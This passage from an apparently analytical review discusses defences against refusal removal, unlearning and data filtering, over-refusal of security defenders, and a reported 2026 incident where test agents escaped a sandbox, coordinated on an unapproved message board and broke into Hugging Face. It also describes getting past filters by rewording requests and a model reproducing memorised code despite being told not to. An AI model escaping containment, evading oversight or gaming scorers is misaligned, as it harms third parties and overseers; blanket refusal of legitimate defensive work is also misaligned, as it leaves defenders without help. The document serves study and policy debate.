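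A more direct approach is to attack the model during training, so that it learns to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. Young's review of the field includes two such methods. One cut the attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from 53% to 10%, and the other cut it by about 95%. A third team planted a decoy for the attacker's software to find and remove instead of the real refusal signal, which reduced the success rate of an attack with Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. The teams that devised the defences reported all these figures themselves.

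Hiding the refusal direction has produced smaller gains. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes, then adjusted later parts of the network so that the model would behave as before. After abliteration, refusal on Llama-3 8B was only 2.16 points higher than with no defence. On Gemma-2 9B it was 14.70 points higher, but the model lost more of its general ability and still produced harmful output about as often as an undefended one.

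Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that most earlier defences share a weakness. They teach a model to withstand the removal of one particular estimate of the refusal direction, so an attacker who makes a different estimate can still find one that works. The team, which works at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, tries to spoil the estimate itself. INSEP trains the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the line between their two averages, which is the line that abliteration relies on. It measures how far apart they are with this ratio:

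separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

The average measures how far a group's activations typically reach along the refusal direction, and the variance measures how spread out they are. In the toy model with two numbers per activation, harmful requests average 7.8 along the direction and harmless ones 2.8. If each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 5² / 2 = 12.5. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other and the variances stay the same, the separability falls to 1² / 2 = 0.5. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other then gets an arrow that has little to do with refusal.

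A model could achieve this overlap by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but then it couldn't refuse the right ones. INSEP therefore also trains the model to keep refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before. To achieve the overlap and preserve this behavior, the model has to base refusal on some feature that the usual subtraction doesn't pick up.

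Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of up to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks, four of which edit the weights. They scored coherence, directness and over-refusal as well as harm. INSEP had the best average score on all eight models. This result shows only how INSEP compares with the other six defences, and the study did not cover hostile retraining.

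A defence against one kind of change can do little against another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used abliteration to test several defences built to withstand hostile retraining. Young reports that, on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against the defended versions, compared with 99% against the undefended one. Young also warns that defences built around the refusal direction could lose their value as people switch to optimisation-based edits, which don't need to estimate that direction.

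It is hard to tell which of these methods is best. Dozens of defences have appeared in a few years, and their designers test them against different attacks, with different assumptions about the attacker and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common set of tests, describes the field as having a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. A defence will usually do well if its designer tests only the attack it was built to stop, but an attacker can choose a different one afterwards.

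One recent defence, as Young describes it, accepts that attackers will remove a model's refusals and makes the altered model answer most hazardous requests with falsehoods. The model would comply with those requests but be unable to help, at least until someone noticed the falsehoods and corrected it.

### Erasing what a model has learned

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breaking, a well-known method for this, retrains the model on both harmless and dangerous text. It keeps the activations for harmless text as they were and pushes those for dangerous text at right angles to their original directions, which is meant to scramble the model's processing of the dangerous subject.

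Researchers usually measure the durability of unlearning by how many steps of hostile retraining it withstands. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights. According to *TamperBench*, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. But in independent tests, Casper and colleagues report, even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The methods that last longer tend to harm the model's general knowledge and fluency.

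An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests why unlearning is so fragile. They applied circuit breaking to a model that had learned about dangerous biology, then retrained it on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The suppression quickly stopped working. The articles could not have taught the model what it now appeared to know, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Circuit breaking had only blocked access to it, much as refusal training does.

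### Never teaching the subject

Training-data filtering avoids this problem because it leaves nothing in the weights to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several models of the same design from scratch, one on the full data and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

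The team had a language model extract the filter's list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple text search for those terms cleared more than nine tenths of the data, so a second model had to review only the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer that plans it in advance, but one that has already trained its model would have to retrain it from scratch.

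Measuring what the models didn't know was difficult. The standard test has four answers per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest one scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

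The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more retraining than any comparable study had used. The models still showed substantial resistance. Retraining on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, left their scores on dangerous biology unchanged.

This attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. The protection therefore depends mainly on suitable material being scarce. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown, and the experiment gives only a minimum estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

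The result also may not hold for the models people worry about most. The study's models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the team stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard test. The test's multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need in a laboratory. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. Large models can also draw general conclusions from scattered pieces of information, so one might infer something dangerous from documents that a filter would classify as harmless.

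Filtering has been less successful with behaviour than with facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data cleaned of toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist hostile retraining better than unfiltered models. Even with facts, according to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole fields of science seems to produce lasting ignorance, while filtering out narrower scientific topics does not. A narrow topic may be easier to reconstruct from related topics left in the data.

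The team also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the scientific documents with subtle and glaring errors, then added the results to the training data. This made the models slightly slower to learn real biology during an attack. However, it often raised their scores on the test of dangerous knowledge, possibly because even wrong biology taught them vocabulary that helped them guess. The researchers found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

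### When someone supplies the missing text

A model can still use information about a subject in its prompt even if that subject was filtered out of its training data. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

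Circuit breaking helped here. Models with both protections failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes the subject, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. But circuit breaking is easy to undo. None of the defences the team tested withstood hostile retraining combined with supplied text.

How serious this gap is depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the right paper. The researchers designed the questions so that a person without expertise could easily answer them from the abstract. They also point out that anyone who can search for the information wouldn't need a model to do so. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can look up a fact in a passage, but not that it could find the relevant papers among thousands, identify which ones are wrong and combine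 the rest into a workable plan.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Biology suits filtering because a developer can remove most of virology and still have a model that writes emails and code. Hacking is harder to separate from what customers pay for, because intruders and the programmers who try to stop them rely on much the same skills. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of a conflict between safety and usefulness.

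In October 2026 Moonshot provided some evidence of how well filtering works here. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The filter did quite well by one measure, in that it doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained on its predecessor. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still gets a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced, even though its developer tried to prevent this.

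There are two likely reasons. Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of relevant material, in which case a stricter one would work better. Or the model may have acquired most of its hacking skill from ordinary programming and general problem-solving, in which case a stricter filter would have to remove material that honest programmers need. The three scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the second seems likely to explain much of the result, since finding a flaw in a program mostly requires reading code carefully.

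The scores also don't show how easily an attacker could restore the missing 9.5 points. Training material for hacking is probably easier to find than material for dangerous biology. Wallace and colleagues used material from security competitions to train gpt-oss to hack. That training made little difference, but a newer model that handles long tasks well might gain more from it.

For now, a developer that filters out hacking material can expect to make its model somewhat worse at hacking, but not to produce the kind of ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues achieved in biology. If hacking skill grows with general programming ability, each new generation of models will also tend to make up for whatever the filter removed.

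### Knowledge in removable parts

Modular training, which Anthropic and the firm AE Studio have studied together, aims to get the benefits of filtering without discarding the data. It tries to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parts of the network during training, so that the developer can remove those parts before publishing the weights. Ordinary unlearning, by contrast, has to suppress knowledge that may be spread throughout a finished model.

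If modular training works, it would solve a practical problem with filtering. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data has to train a second model if vaccine researchers need that knowledge. A single modular training run could produce both models. The developer could offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a hosted service and release only the reduced one to the public.

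Amodei's July statement for Anthropic mentioned the research but gave no results. The most important question is whether the knowledge stays where the developer puts it. If some leaks into the rest of the network, hostile retraining could bring it back quickly, as happens after unlearning. A fair test would give a reduced model the same 10,000 retraining steps as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* and check whether it relearned the subject faster than they did.

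Hacking would probably be the hardest subject to confine to one part of the network. A part that held everything useful for breaking into computers would also hold much of the model's programming skill, and few customers would want the model with that part removed.

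## Do guardrails hinder defenders more than attackers?

A guardrail meant to stop an attack can also stop someone investigating one, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Critics of guardrails have cited the case ever since. It shows a real drawback, but it proves less than many of them think.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had switched off the filters that guard its public services and reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. It had also cut the test environment off from the internet, apart from a channel for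 installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that channel and used it to get out.

They then inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test, and broke in through the part of the site that processes datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, each a copy of a model acting on its own with software tools. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

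The intrusion ended on 13 July, after Hugging Face's staff cut off network access. The damage was limited, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. The agents had read five datasets of solutions to hacking challenges, but Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software that its users download.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, but staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that they first tried hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. With AI, they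 finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Geo.tv's *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with containing the attack, but the disclosure says the team used it to analyse the logs.

At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose models had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It announced its role the next day.

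### Which guardrail got in the way

The first disclosure did not name the hosted models, but Hugging Face's longer account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to a passage quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). According to noze, the guardrails treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one.

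"Refused" suggests that the models declined because of their training, while "blocked", the word in the first disclosure, suggests a filter in front of them. The wording doesn't settle which it was. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, Anthropic's service offers an older, less capable model instead, as Willison saw when he asked Fable to proofread his article about the break-in. The service makes this switch outside the model's weights, so a filter probably stopped at least some of the work on Fable. For Opus, either explanation is possible.

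If a filter was responsible, a system-level guardrail failed the defender. That is a problem for people who cite the incident as a reason to move security out of models and into the systems around them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour outside systems because these can have information that a model lacks. But a filter that reads only the text of a request has no more information about the sender than the model does. Anthropic's service would have needed information showing that the customer was a company investigating a break-in on its own servers.

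The incident also provides little evidence about how well guardrails stop attackers. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the test, so the attacking models didn't have to get past them. OpenAI later stated in a technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. So the same general kind of guardrail that obstructed Hugging Face might have caught the attack if it had been running.

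Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before an incident.

David Sacks went further, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their account. His complaint is fair, although his business depends on open models and he had already opposed restrictions on them.

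The incident is even weaker evidence that defenders need models with their refusals removed. Hugging Face identifies the model as Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, and noze adds that the team ran a version that Nvidia had compressed to need less memory. Cisco Talos calls the model "unconstrained", but Hugging Face does not describe it that way or mention removing refusals.

### How often models refuse defenders

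The best measurements of how often models refuse legitimate defensive work come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI. They analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them, and refused requests for some kinds of work much more often.

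| Task | What it involves | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Closing off ways into a computer | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | Working out what a malicious program does | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | Looking for flaws an intruder could use | 22.7% |
| Incident response | Dealing with an attack | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | Reading records of what happened on a system | 0% |

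The last row seems to conflict with the Hugging Face case, in which guardrails blocked log analysis. The contents of the logs may explain the difference. Campbell and colleagues say that log analysis shared little vocabulary with attacks, whereas Hugging Face's logs were full of live attack code.

In the competition, the models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those that didn't. But Campbell and colleagues found that the overall meaning of a request predicted refusal better than sensitive words and claims of authorisation did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a prediction based on meaning scored 0.827, while one based on those words and claims scored 0.572. The models seem to have refused whatever resembled a harmful request, which includes much defensive work.

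Telling a model that the work was authorised made it more likely to refuse. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned, for example, that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students might have mentioned this mostly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests without the claim. Refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself accounted for most of the gap. Attackers often pretend to have permission, and the models may have learned to treat any such claim as a trick.

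These figures need some caution because the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, all date from 2024. The study also counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, which it identified by matching stock phrases. A student who got a vague answer could rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous agents, which might fail to get help, leave a system exposed and still report the job as finished.

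Figures for newer models are less useful. AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* cites Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all subjects, so it could hide a serious problem for a small group. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the filter interrupted half of those, the interruptions would add only one percentage point to the average.

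A case from June suggests that some newer guardrails are still crude. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, described the "jailbreak" that led the American government to restrict Fable 5. Researchers had asked the model to review code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, with considerable manual work, turned the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that defenders need to be able to ask for this kind of help. A guardrail that can be avoided by rewording a request mainly hinders honest people who say what they are doing.

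The government's reaction gave companies a reason to refuse more requests. It used export controls against Anthropic and at first asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its guardrails. Providers now risk more by helping an attacker, which could lose them permission to sell a model, than by refusing a defender, which could draw a complaint. Willison thinks the threat of export controls has heavily influenced how much help hosted models will give.

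Cisco Talos calls the resulting delay a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. Its argument relies heavily on the Hugging Face case and the study by Campbell and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a third piece of evidence. Talos's parent company also sells security products. Still, Talos makes the useful argument that closed models' abilities made up for their refusals when those models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap.

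### What guardrails cost attackers

Campbell and colleagues write that attackers with unrestricted tools face no such friction, but they tested only requests from defenders. Showing that guardrails hinder defenders more than attackers would require measuring the effect on both.

Some evidence suggests that hosted guardrails stop attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple ways of getting around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer open-weight model, worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. A more skilled attacker would also try harder methods, and hackers have used prompts to get past closed models' guardrails before, as Lawfare's account of the Claude Opus 4.5 attack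 showed.

An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's guardrails can switch to an open-weight model. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Geo.tv that his firm's agents already got results like those in the OpenAI incident without the latest models. But defenders can also switch, as Hugging Face did. If both sides use the same open-weight model, the hosted model's guardrails no longer give either side an advantage.

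Guardrails affect the two sides differently because attackers can switch models more easily. An attacker chooses when to strike and can spend weeks setting up a model beforehand. A defender learns of the attack once it is under way, and may need a manager's approval to send data to a new tool, or new hardware to run it. In an emergency, refusals are therefore likely to hinder an unprepared defender more than an attacker. In routine work, such as checking code before release, a defender has time to rephrase a request or try another model, so the attacker's advantage should be smaller.

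### Access for verified defenders

The most common proposal is to loosen guardrails for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names the two main programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both programmes give selected defenders access to the companies' strongest models for security work.

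Verifying users addresses the weakness that Campbell and colleagues found. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", so the claim is little evidence that the user is a defender. A verified account is harder to fake, and the provider can still monitor it and close it if someone misuses it.

Anthropic used Glasswing to give a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But only about five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had strong abilities of the same kind.

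It is less clear who can join. Anthropic describes the members of Glasswing as trusted defenders. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI urges other defenders to apply for its programme but doesn't state any conditions or waiting time. Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, joined only after the attack. OpenAI, which had an unusually strong reason to hurry, announced that it had admitted the company on 21 July, eight days after the intruder's last recorded action.

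Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that defenders need powerful models "within hours or even minutes" of an attack, not a vetted application programme. Joining such a programme in advance would avoid much of the delay, but a company would have to enrol with every provider whose models it might need. Membership of OpenAI's programme, for example, would not have lifted the guardrails on Claude.

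Defenders with the least help are probably the least likely to enrol. A small hospital may not know such a programme exists until it needs one. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them. Providers could reduce the problem by accepting these defenders quickly, but looser checks would also let in more impostors.

Even a member may be unable to use a hosted model. Hugging Face's logs contained stolen credentials, and the company cited keeping them within its systems as a second benefit of GLM-5.2. Better guardrails on Claude would not have provided this benefit. Governments can also interrupt a hosted service, as the American government did with Fable in June, but not a downloaded copy.

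Providers could also improve the guardrails for everyone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request more by its technical content and less by its topic or the user's stated purpose. A provider would consider how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage that attack could do and how technically complex the request is. It would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing.

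This approach would probably allow most of the analysis of Hugging Face's logs. Explaining what a captured program did on a server is very useful to the server's owner and usually tells the program's author little new. Some requests would remain difficult, because a defender may want a working attack to test a fix, and an intruder could use the same code on a system without the fix. Only knowledge about the user can help in such cases.

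### Do defenders need altered models?

Most of the defenders in these cases could have managed with an ordinary open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, the open-weight Llama, with its guardrails intact, refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude. The security company Irregular gave the official release of GLM-5.3 a much harder test, and it refused none of the 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Cisco Talos observes that attackers mostly don't need abliteration either.

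Ordinary releases do refuse some requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the official GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Claude models did. This could be consistent with Irregular's result if the model refuses requests that look openly malicious but goes along with technical work in a simulated network. In that case, an altered copy could be useful to a team that poses as criminals to test an organisation's defences. It could also suit an autonomous agent that has no one to rephrase a refused request, although a backup model might do just as well.

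Altered models also have drawbacks. Those in Fafuła's share-prediction study used fewer words expressing doubt about their decisions. The effect may not carry over to security, but an investigator deciding whether an intruder is still inside the network has good reason to avoid a model that may understate its uncertainty.

Ordinary open-weight models aren't an easy answer for everyone either. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters (*GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check*, 2026), and even a compressed version needs expensive hardware. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff who run such models for a living, but Talos rightly points out that most organisations have neither.

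They may also be less dependable than their test scores suggest. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in public code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. It might do worse on a company's private code, which it has never seen. In a separate test, it repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular told it not to. A security team would want to know about such lapses before giving the model access to its systems.

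Specialised models could avoid some of these problems. Willison notes that Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a flaw into a working attack, so a provider can already offer similar abilities with different guardrails to different customers. For open-weight models, a developer could train a version to accept malware analysis and incident response but keep its other refusals. Campbell and colleagues similarly recommend training models in general on requests they wrongly refused. A smaller model built mainly to read logs and explain malicious code might run on a hospital's own hardware, though it would have to be shown to work against attacks as large as the one on Hugging Face.

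Most organisations can sensibly prepare by applying for verified access early and keeping an ordinary open-weight model ready on machines they control, whether owned or rented. Altered copies make sense mainly for specialists who have found that the ordinary release refuses something they need.

Removing knowledge from models would hinder defenders more than refusals do. Hugging Face got around a refusal by switching models. If developers filtered attack techniques out of the training data of every open-weight model, a defender in the same position could still download one that wouldn't refuse to read the logs, but it might not be able to interpret them.

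## How much harm do models without guardrails add?

Guardrails hinder some work by defenders and scientists, which is justified only if models without guardrails lead to harm that would not have happened anyway. Journalists and campaigners often try to show this by getting an altered model to explain something terrible, which is weak evidence by itself because the explanation may be wrong or already available in a library.

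### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models and what already protects people against it. The fourth is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. The analyst then assesses how easily defences could adapt and, finally, states the assumptions behind the answer.

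Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the danger, though that did not make them wrong. The team then worked through two cases itself.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
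| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Social media platforms can take images down |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, and several incidents with clear harm |
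| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models on their own systems | The models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their spread, but platforms can act against the images |
| Main assumption | Defenders will keep better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. Making a convincing fake once took some skill with editing software. Now one person can train an open-weight image generator to depict a particular woman, and anyone who gets a copy can produce more pictures of her. She has no protection comparable to a software patch. This misuse doesn't depend on abliteration, since people get around an image generator's guardrails in other ways, including further training.

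How much harm a model appears to add also depends on what it is compared with. Developers often compare a new model with open-weight models that are already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, defines "Limited" cyberattack risk partly as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still make no such systematic comparison.

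There are two ways to measure the harm an altered model adds. One is to compare a world where the model's weights are in circulation with a world where they aren't, which shows what the release added. The other is to compare the altered copy with the original, which shows what the guardrails were preventing. If a model never refused to help with hacking, removing its refusals doesn't increase the danger of hacking, even if publishing the model increased it a great deal.

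### What 2026 did to the verdict on software flaws

The low rating for software flaws rested on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between the two sides. They wrote in February 2024, when models were poor at hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", as The Irish Times reported. Selected defenders got access first, but about five months later Anthropic found similar abilities in the downloadable GLM-5.3. Security researchers told NPR in May that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones, according to WXXI News, though the gap before GLM-5.3 suggests that any such advantage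 would last only months.

A few months may be plenty of time for a large software company but far too little for a hospital with two security staff. The marginal risk can therefore no longer be described as low for everyone. It is probably still modest for organisations that find and patch their flaws quickly, but it may now be serious for those that can't. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, went further in November, saying that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", as Stokel-Walker reported. Kurtz sells protection against such attacks, and he leaves out the hardware needed to run the best open-weight models.

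Evidence of actual attacks has grown since 2024, but much of it concerns closed models. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. The unskilled hacker whom Lawfare described used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even products advertised as having no guardrails may run on a closed model. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd described a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals in 2026. ThreatDown researchers found that its sellers were reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok.

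Removing refusals seems to matter less for hacking than publishing a capable model does. The official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks in Irregular's test, and gpt-oss did not refuse OpenAI's hacking tasks even before OpenAI altered it. An attacker with either model would have had little reason to remove its refusals for hacking.

### Complying, being right and doing harm

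Reports about altered models often fail to separate three measurements. Compliance is whether the model tries to answer a harmful request. Usefulness is whether the answer is correct and would help someone carry out the task. The effect on people is whether anyone does more harm as a result. A model can comply with every request and still give useless answers, and someone who gets a useful answer may never act on it.

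The Financial Times and the security company Alice tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests. The altered Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack. The Llama 3.3 model that the reporters had altered themselves gave the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to discuss. The Irish Times doesn't describe anyone comparing the answers with the results of a web search. Ordinary reference works list toxicity figures for well-known poisons, so the Llama model's answer probably added very little to what a poisoner could already find out. Google replied that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said that it assesses its models' capabilities before release.

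A reply that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing harmful. Young ran two classifiers over the replies that edited models gave when they didn't refuse. One rated 75.1% of them harmful and the other 55.8%, so the measured amount of harmful compliance depends on which classifier is used. The edits raised no model's general ability by more than 0.9 percentage points and sometimes lowered it, by as much as 4.2 points.

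Few studies have compared altered models with their originals on whole tasks. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four such pairs on 30 small security tasks, such as locating a flaw in a program or writing a report on it. The models worked as agents, using software tools in a sealed environment, and each attempted every task five times. Automatic checks decided whether each attempt succeeded.

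| Model | Original's success rate | Altered version's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The original 31-billion-parameter Gemma never refused in the recorded runs, so the disappearance of refusals can't explain why the altered versions did better. The original tended to fail later, for example by reading the right file and then naming the wrong function. The improvement was not specific to security work either, since the altered Gemmas were also much better at ordinary programming tasks. David and Gervais warn that the altered copies may differ from the originals in other ways too.

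The altered Llama failed in a different way, mishandling its tools in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. The small drop for Qwen could easily be due to chance. No model in any family completed the hardest tasks, which were to show that a flaw could be triggered and to verify that a patch worked. These models are far smaller than the best open-weight ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do. The results do show that an altered copy can be more willing to comply than its original but worse at the tasks.

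An altered model can also be more useful for legitimate work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compares how an original and an abliterated Llama translate and summarise court material. Abliteration made almost no difference to the translations. But automated graders marked 12.3% of the original's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% of the altered model's, and a manual check found that the original sometimes left out crucial details of the offence. Abliteration also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 14.5% to 55.5%. A publicly available altered copy of the same Llama reached 82.5%.

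Each of these studies compares particular copies, and abliteration can have side effects, such as the added optimism that Fafuła measured. A high compliance score therefore doesn't show what the altered copy can do. Multiple-choice tests like those in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* come closer, but they measure a model's knowledge, not whether a person could use it.

### Biology

The best evidence of AI's effect on people comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned each person to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process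 of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

AI made no detectable difference to the main measure, which was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

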